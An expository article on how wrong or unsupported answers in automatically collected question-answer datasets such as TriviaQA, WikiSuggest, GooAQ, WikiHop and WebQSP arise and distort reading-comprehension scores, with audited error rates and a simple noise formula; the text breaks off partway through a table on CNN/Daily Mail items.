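# How noise in automatically collected question-answer data distorts reading-comprehension scores

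## What automatically collected question-answer data are

In computer science, reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from an accompanying document. A dataset for the task consists of triples of a question, a document and an answer. People can write the triples by hand, or a program can assemble them from existing material such as questions typed into a search engine, trivia sites, news stories and their summaries, and knowledge bases, which are databases that store facts as links between named things. Nobody reads most of the automatically collected triples before a system trains on them, and in some of them the answer is wrong, or it is right but a reader couldn't tell that from the document.

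### The task and its scores

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, expressed the task as a conditional probability, p(a | c, q), the chance that a is the answer given a context document c and a question q. Training adjusts a system until it gives the known answers a high probability, and researchers then test it on triples of document, question and answer that it has not seen. A system can often answer without the document. One Daily Mail headline, with a word blanked out, ran "Could Saccharin help beat X?" A program that had only counted words in the newspaper would fill in "cancer" without reading the article, because the Daily Mail so often describes things as beating cancer. Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced every name in their data with an arbitrary marker and reshuffled the markers each time a system loaded an example.

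An extractive answer is a stretch of words copied from the document. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) use only extractive answers in *SQuAD*, the paper that introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the passage mentions water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the answer is "gravity". A generated answer is one the system composes, and its words need not occur in the document. Choi, Polosukhin and colleagues (2016), in *Coarse-to-Fine Question Answering for Long Documents*, give the example of a film's genre, which a reader can often tell from a text that never mentions it. In WikiReading, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia articles with facts from the knowledge base Wikidata, they found the answer word for word in only 47.1% of the examples.

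To score a system, researchers compare what it returns with the answer key, meaning the answers the dataset counts as correct, whether or not they are. Exact match is the share of questions where the system's answer is the same string as an answer in the key, after minor clean-up; Rajpurkar and colleagues ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It treats both answers as bags of words and combines two fractions:

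- precision P = shared words / words in the system's answer
- recall R = shared words / words in the key's answer
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the key has "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". Without "the", the key's answer has four words and the system's has two, both of which match. So P is 1, R is 0.5, F1 is 0.67, and exact match is 0. If the key lists several answers, the system gets the best F1 among them, and the reported score is the average over all questions. Partial matches like this are common enough to lower human scores too. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%, and most mismatches came from including or omitting an extra phrase. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a dataset of trivia questions, is slightly more lenient because it also accepts any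 alternative name that Wikipedia lists for the answer.

Both scores compare the system's answer only with a few reference answers, not with the document, so a system that found the answer in the text gets the same score as one that remembered it or guessed correctly.

### From hand-written questions to collected ones

According to Hermann and colleagues, collections of documents, questions and answers before 2015 contained only hundreds of examples, enough to test a system but too few to train one. MCTest, a well-known hand-made set from 2013, had 660 short stories with four questions each. *Building Large Machine Reading-Comprehension Datasets using Paragraph Vectors* (2016) reported that neural networks reached about 53% accuracy on one such small dataset, presumably because there was too little data to train them. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*,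 Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) also named the shortage of human-annotated data as a key obstacle to work on reading comprehension.

The worry was that a model with many parameters could overfit, memorising a small training set and learning little that applies to new data. Overfitting happens even with fairly large training sets. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a classifier with 180 million features on more than 80,000 questions, and it scored an F1 of 91.7% on those questions and 51.0% on new ones.

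Writing questions by hand was not prohibitively expensive. For SQuAD, crowdworkers earned $9 an hour and spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and marking the answers in the text. At that pace, the 23,215 paragraphs would have taken about 1,550 hours and cost about $14,000 for 107,785 questions, not counting the extra answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues bought for the test questions. A million questions would have cost about ten times as much, and someone would have had to recruit and supervise the workers.

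Hermann and colleagues used a program to generate about 1.26 million training questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Both news sites summarised each article in a few bullet points. The program blanked out one name in a bullet point, making the sentence a question and the missing name its answer, as in "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says". In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that the good datasets were too small and the large ones were "semi-synthetic", with fill-in-the-blank items that did not much resemble questions people ask.

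Publishers write bullet points to summarize a particular article, so each bullet point comes with its article. Trivia questions and search-engine queries have no article attached, so a program that builds triples from them has to find a document for each one. It needs a rule for deciding that a document answers the question, and researchers took this rule from another field.

### Distant supervision

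The term "distant supervision" took hold in relation extraction, the task of pulling facts out of text, such as who founded a company or where a person was born. Systems used to learn this from sentences that people had labelled one by one. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) instead took the labels from Freebase, a large public knowledge base. Their program searched Wikipedia for sentences that named two things Freebase linked, and treated each such sentence as an example of the link. Freebase supplied 1.8 million instances of relations, compared with around 17,000 in hand-labelled training sets. Mintz and colleagues acknowledged forerunners, including work from 1999 on weakly labelled biological text. The term now covers any automatic labelling of text from an outside source of answers or facts, on the assumption that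 text containing the answer also supports it.

Mintz and colleagues themselves gave an example of how the assumption can fail. Freebase records that Virginia contains Richmond and that France contains Nantes. A program can learn how English expresses containment from "Richmond, the capital of Virginia", but not from a sentence about Henry's Edict of Nantes and the Protestants of France, even though it names both places. They wrote that a sentence naming a related pair only "might express that relation". Their program still collected evidence from every such sentence, and they relied on the large number of sentences to outweigh the misleading ones.

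In *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010) considered it too strong to assume that all sentences mentioning two related entities express the relation. They checked the assumption by hand on 100 sentences for each of three relations. It failed 31% of the time on average in the New York Times and roughly half as often in Wikipedia. The highest failure rate in the New York Times was 38%, for nationality. People mostly make news in their own country, so reporters name the person and the country together without needing to mention citizenship. The assumption failed less often in Wikipedia partly because Freebase drew much of its content from there.

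They replaced this assumption with a weaker one, that at least one sentence mentioning a related pair expresses the relation. The weaker assumption is more plausible, but it makes training harder because the training data no longer show which sentence that is. *A Survey of Deep Learning Methods for Relation Extraction* (Kumar, 2017) describes this as labeling a bag of sentences instead of each sentence.

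Question answering took over the strong form first. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, had several sets of questions with answers but no documents, and cited Mintz and colleagues as the model for filling the gap. For each question their program did the following:

1. It fetched the five Wikipedia articles that best matched the question.
2. It threw out every paragraph that did not contain the answer string, along with very short and very long paragraphs and those that lacked the names in the question.
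3. It compared the words around each remaining occurrence of the answer with the words of the question, and kept up to five paragraphs with the most overlap.

Those paragraphs became training data. The later steps make a bad paragraph less likely, but no step checks whether a reader could get the answer from the remaining text.

To build TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues assumed that a document answers a question if it contains the answer string. They gathered about 95,000 questions from trivia websites, searched the web and Wikipedia for documents, and kept only the documents that contained the answer string. This test is looser than the one used in relation extraction, which required a single sentence to name both entities in a fact. In TriviaQA, the answer string can appear anywhere in a document, and the documents average 2,895 words.

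An example from TriviaQA shows how a document can contain the answer string and still be useless as evidence. The question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt in the Second World War to capture islands in the Aegean. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. One passage in the dataset explains that the failed campaign inspired a 1957 novel of that name and then the film, so anyone who reads it can answer. Another possible passage describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 British-American war film and names its director, but doesn't mention the campaign. It would still count as evidence because it contains the answer string. A system could pick the right title from it by matching the year and genre, without using the link to the campaign that the question asks about.

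By the check that Joshi and colleagues made, the assumption held for more than three quarters of their questions.

### Wrong answers and unsupported answers

An automatically collected triple can have two faults, which affect scores differently. One is a spurious answer, an answer in the key that is wrong for its question. Choi and colleagues collected questions from Google's search suggestions and took the answers from the short-answer box that Google sometimes shows with its results. One pair was "what time is half time in rugby" with the answer "80 minutes, 40 minutes", which combines the length of a match with the length of a half. Exact match against that key would reject the answer "after 40 minutes" and accept "80 minutes, 40 minutes". A filter removed this pair because the answer string did not occur in the document, but other wrong pairs got through.

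The passage about the director of *The Guns of Navarone* contains the correct answer but does not support it. The title is a spurious match there, meaning that the answer string appears without answering the question. A system that names the film should be marked correct for knowing the answer, but the mark does not show that it read and understood the passage. Spurious matches do more direct harm during training, because the system learns to connect the question with an unrelated sentence.

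The two faults, wrong answers and useless documents, often occur together. If a filter requires the document to contain the answer string, any wrong answer that passes is a spurious match. But a useless document can also be paired with a correct answer.

A triple is a grounded pair if its answer is right and the given document supports it. A dataset's noise rate is the share of its items that are not grounded pairs. This rate counts wrong and unsupported answers together, so two datasets with the same noise rate can distort scores in quite different ways. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 questions that a neural network had got wrong on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA. None of the documents contained the evidence in 19 of them, and the answer key was wrong in only 3. Because the sample included only the network's errors, these counts are weak evidence of how common each fault is in the whole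 dataset. The difference is unsurprising, though, since trivia enthusiasts wrote the answers and a program found the documents. In another 3 cases, the network gave a valid answer that the key did not list, which can only lower a score.

### Test questions from the same source

Researchers normally hold back part of a dataset for testing, so that a system cannot answer the test questions by remembering its training examples. In automatically collected data, the same program has usually processed both the test and training parts. Joshi and colleagues split their questions at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development (tuning a system before its final test) and 10% for testing. Choi and colleagues used 70%, 10% and 20%. Hermann and colleagues split by date, with test articles from April 2015 and training articles from earlier months. This keeps the news stories separate, but the questions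 in both parts are still made by the same method.

A split like this guards against memorised examples but not against a mistake that the program makes repeatedly. For example, a search engine's answer box might tend to give the length of a match when somebody asks about half time. Pairs with that mistake would fall on both sides of the split, and a system that learned the mistake in training would earn marks for it in the test. If mistakes have no pattern, a system cannot learn them from other examples, so it mostly loses the mark on those test questions.

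People can break the link by rechecking the test questions. SQuAD's questions were already written by people, and Rajpurkar and colleagues had other crowdworkers answer every development and test question again. For 2.6% of these questions, at least one of these workers marked the question unanswerable from the paragraph. Joshi and colleagues gave an annotator a sample of their development and test questions with the documents, and told the annotator to abstain where the documents lacked the necessary facts. The questions the annotator answered correctly became a verified subset, the part of a test set whose items a person has checked against the documents. Joshi and colleagues scored their systems separately on this subset and left the training data as the program had made them.

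## How wrong and unsupported answers enter a dataset

A collection program usually takes the question, the answer and the document from different places, and most errors arise when it combines them. A search engine may pick a wrong answer. If people who knew the answer wrote it down and a program looked for a document later, the answer is usually right, but the document may not support it.

### Search-engine answer boxes

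The rugby question came from WikiSuggest, a dataset that Choi and colleagues built in four steps:

1. A program collected questions from Google Suggest, the service that completes a query while somebody types it.
2. It submitted each question to Google Search.
3. When Google showed a box with a short answer from Wikipedia, the program stored the question, the answer and the whole Wikipedia article.
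4. It deleted every triple whose answer string did not occur in the article.

About 3.47 million triples of question, answer and article remained. The questions average five words and the articles nearly 6,000. In a good triple, the question is how many people died in the Joplin tornado, the answer is "158 people", and the article reports that number of deaths.

Google's software chose the answer in step 3, and nobody checked it. The box can show text that shares words with the query but does not answer it. For "what are dried red grapes called", the correct answer is raisins, but the stored answer was "dry red wines", from the article on Burgundy wine. One sentence in that article mentions dry red wines made from Pinot noir grapes, so it contains most of the question's words or close variants.

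The filter in step 4 removed the rugby pair but could not remove the one about grapes, because an answer box that copies from an article mostly copies strings that appear in the article, whether or not they are the right answers. The filter is good at removing answers that Google had merged or reformatted, but some of those may have been correct, such as a date written in a different order from the article's.

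Choi and colleagues examined 50 triples that had passed the filter. In 54% the article supported a correct answer. In another 20% the answer string occurred only in an irrelevant context, and in 26% the answer was wrong for the question, for a total noise rate of 46%. With only 50 triples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 60%, but even the lower figure would mean that a third of the data is bad.

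Even when a triple is a grounded pair, most occurrences of its answer string can be spurious matches. In WikiSuggest the answer string occurs 13.95 times in the article on average, compared with 1.22 times in WikiReading. Short answers such as a year or a surname recur throughout a long article. Choi and colleagues give the example of "2012", which might appear many times but only once in connection with the question.

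*GooAQ* (2021), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, describes a larger collection from the same search engine. Its program entered question words such as "who" and "shouldn't" into Google's autocomplete, then used the results to start new queries. The program gathered more than 5 million questions in six months. It dropped any with fewer than five tokens (words or punctuation marks), because these are often incomplete. Google showed an answer box for somewhat more than half of the rest, which left about 3.1 million pairs.

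GooAQ stores answers without supporting documents because it tests what a system can answer from memory. It therefore had no answer-string filter, and nobody can compute its noise rate in the sense used here, only check whether its answers are right. Three crowdworkers rated each of about 2,500 random question-answer pairs. By majority vote, they judged 98.6% of the questions sensible and 94.5% of the answers to those questions valid.

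The average combines very different acceptance rates for different kinds of answer. Workers accepted 98.9% of the lists and 95.5% of the passages of text, which together make up 2.7 million of the 3.1 million pairs. They accepted only 76.0% of the short answers that Google had cut out of a passage. This last figure is the more useful one for reading-comprehension datasets, which mostly use short answers. It implies an error rate of 24%, close to the 26% of answers that were wrong in WikiSuggest, but the WikiSuggest figure comes from only 50 triples, so the closeness may be partly luck.

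The rejected pairs show what the software got wrong. One pair gave 262 as the number of working days in Malaysia in January 2020, which is a plausible total for the whole year. The query "what is the difference between mexican and spanish" triggered Google's time-zone converter, so the answer was that Madrid is seven hours ahead of Mexico City. Someone who asked how long it takes to get through John Wayne Airport got a list of time ranges, "0-10 Min.", "11-20 Min." and "21+ Min.", with no indication of which applied.

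Workers can spot errors like these without looking anything up. They were told not to use Google, which kept them from confirming an answer with the search engine that had supplied it. It also meant that they could miss a wrong but plausible number. *GooAQ* includes one such case among the examples that introduce the dataset. The question is how many calories 30 minutes of CrossFit burns, and the answer is 260, but Google took that number from a passage about a 115-pound person running. Anyone who saw only "260 calories" would have little reason to object, so the true error rate for short answers is probably higher than 24%.

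### Wikidata facts and Wikipedia articles

Wikidata stores facts as statements about an item, each with a property and a value. For the item Paris, the property "country" has the value France. Hewlett, Lacoste and colleagues (2016) built *WikiReading* by joining these statements to Wikipedia. They merged all values that shared an item and a property into one answer, replaced each item with the text of its Wikipedia article, and discarded items that had no article. The property serves as the question. This produced 18.58 million triples of article, property and answer, with 867 different properties.

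WikiReading takes its answers from Wikidata rather than from software that guesses them. Choi and colleagues worked with a subset of its longer articles and reported no false answers. Problems arise when a Wikidata fact is paired with an article, because the article's writers were not trying to state everything that Wikidata records about the subject. Choi and colleagues name "sister" and "elevation above sea level" as properties for which the articles gave no clue. They also show a spurious match. Wikidata gives Saint Petersburg as the place of death of Alexander Friedmann, a Russian physicist. According to the article, Friedmann lived in Saint Petersburg for much of his life and died of typhoid fever caught on the way back from a holiday in Crimea. The passage contains the answer string but doesn't mention where he died.

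Hewlett and colleagues found the answer word for word in 45.6% of the triples, slightly below the 47.1% that Choi and colleagues counted later. Some of the other answers can still be inferred from the text, so the remaining triples should not all be treated as noise. For example, one article describes the Folkart Towers as standing in the Turkish city of Izmir. The property is "country" and the answer is "Turkey", which a reader can infer even if the word doesn't appear.

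*From Dataset Recycling to Multi-Property Extraction and Beyond* (2020) has a better measure. For a reworked version of WikiReading, annotators judged whether each value in the test set appeared in the article or could be inferred from it, and marked 28% of the property-value pairs as unanswerable. The work took about two and a half minutes per article, and some of it required knowledge of chemistry or biological classification. About 53% of WikiReading's triples lack the answer string. If no more than 28% of those same triples were unanswerable, at least a quarter would be answerable without the string. A string filter would discard those good triples and keep the one about Friedmann.

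Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, built the WikiHop dataset from questions that such a filter rejects, namely WikiReading questions whose answer the item's own article does not state. A program starts at that article and follows hyperlinks to others, in chains of up to three articles. Each chain ends at the correct answer or at another name of the same type. The first paragraphs of the articles along these chains become the documents for the question, and the names at the ends become the answer options.

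One question asks which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. The article on the gardens mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea. The article on Mumbai mentions India, while the one on the Arabian Sea mentions India, Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. To answer the question, a reader has to connect the gardens to Mumbai and Mumbai to India.

Each article in a chain of links mentions the next thing in the chain, but the articles together may not state the fact. Wikidata and Wikipedia can also disagree, for example about a date of birth. The program treats a value as false if Wikidata does not list it, so a true answer can end up among the wrong options.

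Welbl and colleagues annotated 100 items and found that the distant-supervision assumption failed in 20. In 12 of these the answer did not follow from the documents, and in 8 Wikidata and Wikipedia conflicted. They noted that the proportion was similar to what Riedel and colleagues had found for relation extraction. In another 26 items, the documents supported both the listed answer and at least one other option. For example, Suffolk and England are both reasonable answers for the administrative area that contains West Suffolk. Welbl and colleagues did not count these items as failures, which is fair as a test of their assumption. But a system that answers "England" when the key has "Suffolk" is marked wrong, and with these items included, a careful reader could be mis-scored on 46% of the sample.

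Crowdworkers also checked the facts, seeing each completed fact and only the articles on the path to the correct answer. Where at least two of the three workers agreed, 59.8% of the facts followed from the text, 14.2% were likely and 25.9% did not follow. Agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.253 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and workers evidently differed on where to draw the line between "likely" and "does not follow".

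The same method produced MedHop, a small dataset about interactions between drugs. Its facts came from DrugBank, a database of medicines, and its documents were abstracts of research papers. An annotator judged that the documents implied the answer or made it likely in 68% of the sampled items. Most failures occurred because the chain depended on an interaction between two proteins that one of the abstracts did not state.

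Following links also created a problem separate from wrong answers, because some documents predicted the answer. If the article on London was among the documents, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom, whatever the question. Welbl and colleagues wrote a simple rule that picked the option most often correct when a given document was present, and it scored 74.6% without reading the question or the documents' text. They then deleted the questions in which such pairings were common, which lowered the rule's score to 36.7% and shrank the training set from 527,773 questions to 43,738.

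### Question sets built on knowledge graphs

Some question sets have no documents, and a system is supposed to answer them from a knowledge graph, a knowledge base that a program can search by following links from one fact to the next. Errors in the answer key matter here as they do elsewhere, and the most thorough recent audit of automatically and semi-automatically built question sets covers this kind. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 sets. They took 100 pairs from WebQSP and 300 from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), because most research on the subject relies on those two, and 60 from each of the others. By their count, nearly 30 systems published between 2023 and 2025 reported results on WebQSP, CWQ or both. Two annotators judged every pair separately and settled their disagreements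 by discussion.

They report that 57% of pairs are correct on average, but the rates they list for individual sets average about 56%. The rate was 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for CWQ. MetaQA, a set of questions about films, had the lowest rate at 20%, though their text elsewhere gives 25%. FreebaseQA had the highest at 98.7%. That figure cannot be exact if the sample was 60 pairs, since 59 correct answers would make 98.3%, but the set is clearly much cleaner than the rest.

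Some of the answers were wrong. The WebQSP question "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" had the answer "2005". A CWQ question asked for the time zone of a place whose time zone is Central Western, so it contained its own answer, but the answer key listed three forms of government. Other answer keys were incomplete. One question asked which heraldic supporters the British coat of arms includes, and the key listed the lion but not the unicorn, so a system that answers with the unicorn gets no credit.

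Many wrong answers were once right. WebQSP named Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, an office he held from 2011 to 2016. FreebaseQA named Karl Lagerfeld, who died in 2019, as the current creative director of Chanel. These errors arise after a dataset is finished, so checking answers during collection cannot prevent them. The only defence is to leave out questions with words like "now" and "currently", or to attach a date to them.

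Faulty questions also counted as flaws in a dataset. WebQSP includes the question "What does George Wilson do for a living?", which could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, one in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace* or any of several athletes. It also includes a question about what to do in Atlanta today with children, which no knowledge graph can answer.

WebQSP's questions, like WikiSuggest's, began as Google Suggest queries, but people supplied the answers. Crowdworkers answered the questions in the original collection, and WebQSP's annotators then used an interface that guided them through choosing the entity, the relation and any constraints for a formal query against Freebase. Zhang and colleagues still rejected 48% of the pairs they sampled. CWQ inherited WebQSP's problems because a program built its questions by extending WebQSP's formal queries, and crowdworkers then reworded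 the questions. FreebaseQA also started from pairs matched by a program, which linked trivia questions to Freebase facts, but people then checked each match for relevance and correctness. The contrast suggests that it matters less whether people are involved than whether someone checks the finished pair and can reject it. The evidence for this is limited, since FreebaseQA is the only good set in the comparison. Its questions are also much easier. GPT-4o, a language model released by OpenAI in 2024, got 90.39% of them right by exact match without access to Freebase.

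A strict standard explains part of the 57%. Zhang and colleagues faulted a MetaQA question about the films of the director of *Rosemary's Baby* because the answer key omitted a 2023 release, although the dataset dates from 2018. They also objected to "pungency" as the answer to what Scoville units measure, because "spiciness" would also be correct. More than 52% of WebQSP's answers were right when the dataset came out, but the lower figure is the relevant one for scoring a system in 2025 or 2026.

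Newer datasets can also contain many bad question-answer pairs. Dynamic-KGQA, from 2025, uses language models to write questions from a knowledge graph, and only 45% of its sampled pairs passed review. One question asks for an athlete from Novosibirsk with the same nationality as the owner of a Russian shipbuilding company. Every Russian athlete from the city is a correct answer, but the key accepts only one name. The model wrote the question to fit that answer without checking whether others would fit too.

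Zhang and colleagues built their own dataset, KGQAGen-10k, in a way that guards against this. A language model writes the question, the answers and a formal query, and a program runs the query against Wikidata and compares the results with the proposed answers. When they inspected 300 of the 10,787 questions, 96% were accurate. They were judging their own work, and running the query can't show that it matches the English question. Even so, 96% is far above 45%, and a language model wrote the questions in both cases.

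### Trivia questions and retrieved documents

In TriviaQA, the main risk comes from the documents, as the sample of errors suggested. Joshi and colleagues took questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and dropped questions shorter than four tokens, most of which were too simple or too vague. They then searched for documents in two ways.

For the web part, a program searched Bing for each question, leaving the answer out of the query so that the results would not lean towards pages that merely mentioned it. The program removed the trivia websites and any page whose address contained "trivia", "question" or "answer", since such a page might contain the question and answer side by side. It then downloaded the top ten remaining pages. For the Wikipedia part, software called TAGME identified the people, places and things mentioned in each question, and the program fetched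 their articles.

The last step, the answer-string filter, removed roughly one question in eight and one document in ten. It cut the collection from 110,495 to 95,956 questions and from about 740,000 to 662,659 documents.

A document can pass all these checks and still not help answer the question, like the passage about the director of *The Guns of Navarone*. TAGME can pick the wrong subject. Trivia questions also tend to contain several clues, some of which may not appear in any of the documents.

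Joshi and colleagues' annotator, whose correct answers became the verified subset, matched the key on 79.7% of 986 questions from the Wikipedia part and 75.4% of 1,345 from the web part. Some of the failures may not reflect missing evidence, because a question also failed when the annotator made a mistake or the key was wrong, even though the documents may have contained the evidence. The instructions had the opposite effect, since the annotator needed only the minimum facts that identified the answer. For example, one question describes a man who became president of the Mormons, led their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City. A document that said only that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City was enough.

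The check also tested only whether a reader could find the answer somewhere in the documents, not how many of the other mentions were useless. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (Swayamdipta, Parikh and Kwiatkowski, 2017) gives an example. The question is "Which US artist married Lee Krasner in 1945?", the answer is Jackson Pollock, and the document is Krasner's Wikipedia article. Early on, the article mentions that her interest in a geometric style faded after her relationship with Pollock began. A heading about Pollock's influence and a remark on his career follow. The article describes the wedding only after about 4,000 words, and a reader must work out from the preceding sentence that "that year" means 1945. A later sentence mentions the marriage without the date. This question would pass such a check even though nearly every occurrence of "Pollock"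 in the document is a spurious match.

### Aliases

The key for the Krasner question lists "Jackson Pollock", "Pollock" and "Pollock, Jackson". Without "Pollock", a system that copied the surname from the wedding passage would get no credit on exact match. Joshi and colleagues found that 92.85% of the answers in a sample of 200 questions were titles of Wikipedia articles. The key includes Wikipedia aliases for such answers, so aliases affect nearly the whole dataset.

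Some of the added names refer to something other than the answer. *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter* (Cheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question whose answer is the American comedian Joan Rivers and whose aliases include "Diary of a Mad Diva", a book she wrote. Wikipedia probably redirected the book's title to Rivers's article, which helps readers of an encyclopedia but puts a wrong answer in the dataset. Cheng and colleagues call this shift from the answer's meaning to a related one semantic drift.

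A bad alias adds a spurious answer to the key, so a system that names the book gets full marks. It also creates more spurious matches in the document. In the example from Cheng and colleagues, "Joan Rivers" appears three times, but only two of those mentions support the answer, and another paragraph matches only because it contains the book's title. A program that looks for any string in the key finds four matches, half of them spurious. A short alias also creates spurious matches, even when it is correct, since "Pollock" appears in many more places than "Jackson Pollock".

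It is unclear how many of TriviaQA's aliases are wrong. Joshi and colleagues scored their annotator against the original answers, so the 79.7% and 75.4% figures don't measure errors in the aliases. Leaving aliases out also causes problems. Zhang and colleagues found a WebQSP question that asks what the Australian dollar is called, for which the accepted answers include "AUD" but not "Australian dollar".

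### The audited rates compared

| Dataset | Source of the answers and documents | Items checked | Error rate | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSuggest | Google answer box, Wikipedia article | 50 | 46% | Wrong answer (26%) or no support in the article (20%) |
| GooAQ, all answers | Google answer box, no document | about 2,500 | 5.5% | Answer not valid, among sensible questions |
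| GooAQ, short answers cut from passages | Google answer box, no document | part of the same sample | 24.0% | The same |
| WikiReading, reworked version | Wikidata, Wikipedia article | the test set | 28% | Value neither in the article nor inferable from it |
| WikiHop | Wikidata, linked Wikipedia articles | 100 | 20% | Answer does not follow, or the sources conflict |
| MedHop | DrugBank, research abstracts | 100 | 32% | Answer neither follows nor is likely |
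| WebQSP | Freebase, through human annotators | 100 | 48% | Wrong, outdated or incomplete answer, or faulty question |
| CWQ | Freebase, through extended WebQSP queries | 300 | 50.7% | The same |
| FreebaseQA | Trivia sites matched to Freebase, then human checks | 60 | 1.3% | The same |
| KGQAGen-10k | Wikidata, with a language model | 300 | 4% | Inaccurate pair |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia part | Trivia sites, Wikipedia articles | 986 | 20.3% | Annotator could not match the key from the documents |
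| TriviaQA, web part | Trivia sites, web pages | 1,345 | 24.6% | The same |

The error rates can't be ranked against each other because the definition of an error, given in the last column, differs from row to row. A correct answer that its document doesn't support is an error in WikiSuggest, but this kind of error can't occur in GooAQ or WebQSP, which have no documents. Ambiguous questions counted as errors in WebQSP, but WikiHop's 26 items with several plausible answers did not. By Zhang and colleagues' criteria, WikiHop's error rate would be about as high as WebQSP's.

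The audits also differed in what the auditors saw and in how the data had been filtered. GooAQ's workers had no reference to consult. TriviaQA's annotator had to find the answer in the documents, while MedHop's had the easier task of approving an answer already on the page. The rates for WikiSuggest and TriviaQA were measured after the program had deleted every document without the answer string, whereas WikiReading's 28% comes from data that had no such filter.

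Sample size matters most for the knowledge-graph sets and WikiSuggest. With 60 pairs and a rate near one half, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so ten-point differences between those sets mean little. Comparisons between rows from the same audit are the safest. Zhang and colleagues used one protocol for CWQ and FreebaseQA, and sampling error could not explain the gap of nearly 50 points between them. Joshi and colleagues also used one protocol for the two parts of TriviaQA, and their samples are large enough to be fairly sure that the web documents were the less reliable evidence.

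## How errors in the answer key raise or lower a score

Noise raises a system's score if the system matches the answer key more often on the bad items than on the good ones, and lowers it if the system matches less often. A dataset's noise rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether its scores are too high or too low.

### The basic relation

Suppose a test set has N items and a noise rate of n, so (1 − n) × N items are grounded pairs and n × N are not. Let a be a system's accuracy on the grounded pairs and g its guess rate, which is how often it matches the answer key on the rest. The system earns a × (1 − n) × N marks on the grounded pairs and g × n × N marks on the others. Dividing the total by N gives:

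observed accuracy = (1 − n) × a + n × g

Subtracting a from both sides gives the error in the score:

observed accuracy − a = n × (g − a)

The score is too low if the system's guess rate on the bad items is below its accuracy on the grounded pairs, and too high if the guess rate is above it. With a noise rate of 20% and an accuracy of 90% on the grounded pairs, a guess rate of 10% produces a score of 74%, and a guess rate of 95% produces a score of 91%. Guess rates can be that high if the bad items follow a pattern that the system learned in training. Some of the "guesses" may also be answers the system already knows.

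The formula doesn't cover keys that reject correct answers on grounded pairs, which lower the measured value of a. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, had a key written with an underscore, "entire_limb", so exact match rejected "the entire limb". After *AusClinBench* converted 11 such items to multiple choice, every model's score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points, although the answer options may also have made the items easier.

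For two systems tested on the same items, the formula gives the gap between their scores:

observed gap = (1 − n) × (a₁ − a₂) + n × (g₁ − g₂)

If both systems have the same guess rate, noise multiplies the gap between their scores by 1 − n, where n is the noise rate. If the weaker system has a high enough guess rate, it scores higher than the stronger one. At 25% noise, its advantage in guessing must be more than three times its disadvantage in reading. At the 46% that Choi and colleagues found in their WikiSuggest sample, a system that is 10 points worse on the grounded pairs needs a guess rate only about 12 points higher to get the better score.

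Random mistakes in the key are much less likely to change rankings. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) analyses classification with c possible answers, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other c − 1. If the noise also falls evenly on all items, its result gives a guess rate of (1 − a) / (c − 1), where a is the system's true accuracy, because a system matches a wrong label only if it happens to make the same mistake. With 26 possible answers and an accuracy of 90%, that happens 0.4% of the time. Every system's score then falls, but a better system still scores higher unless nearly all of the labels are wrong. When the noise is uneven, the score also depends on the covariance between a system's accuracy and the noise rate across items. A system loses more if the bad labels fall on items where it would otherwise do well, and this can change the order.

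*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that accuracy is robust to wrong labels, assuming that a wrong label depends only on the true one. Automatically collected answers often break that assumption. Google's answer box returned "dry red wines" for a question about dried red grapes because of the question's wording, and a system that matches words could easily make the same mistake.

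### CNN/Daily Mail

The CNN and Daily Mail questions of Hermann and colleagues allow a calculation with real numbers. Their program prepared each question in four steps:

1. It split the article and the bullet points into words and put them in lower case.
2. It found the names and ran coreference resolution, which groups the expressions that refer to the same person or thing.
3. It replaced every expression in a group with one numbered marker.
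4. It blanked out one marker in a bullet point. The same marker had to occur in the article.

Because journalists wrote the bullet points, the hidden name is usually the right one. Most of the problems come from the second and third steps. One question asks which rapper was disgusted and cancelled a show for entity 280, while the article reports that a rapper cancelled a show for entity 249. Both markers stand for the same group, but the software failed to connect them, and a reader of the processed text can't connect them either. Another question gives pilot error and snow as the reasons for somebody's plane crash, and the article mentions several people on board. A reader who saw the real names might remember the accident, but the markers hide them.

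In 2016, Chen and colleagues classified 100 random items from this dataset's CNN development set by hand and tested two systems on them. One was a neural network that compares the question with the context of each word in the article. The other was a classifier with eight kinds of hand-designed features, such as how often a marker occurs and whether the same words surround it and the blank.

| Kind of item | Items | Neural network correct | Feature classifier correct |
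|---|---|---|---|
| Same words around the blank and the answer | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| One sentence paraphrases the question | 41 | 39 | 32 |
| Partial clues | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| Several sentences needed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Answerable items** | **75** | **70** | **60** |
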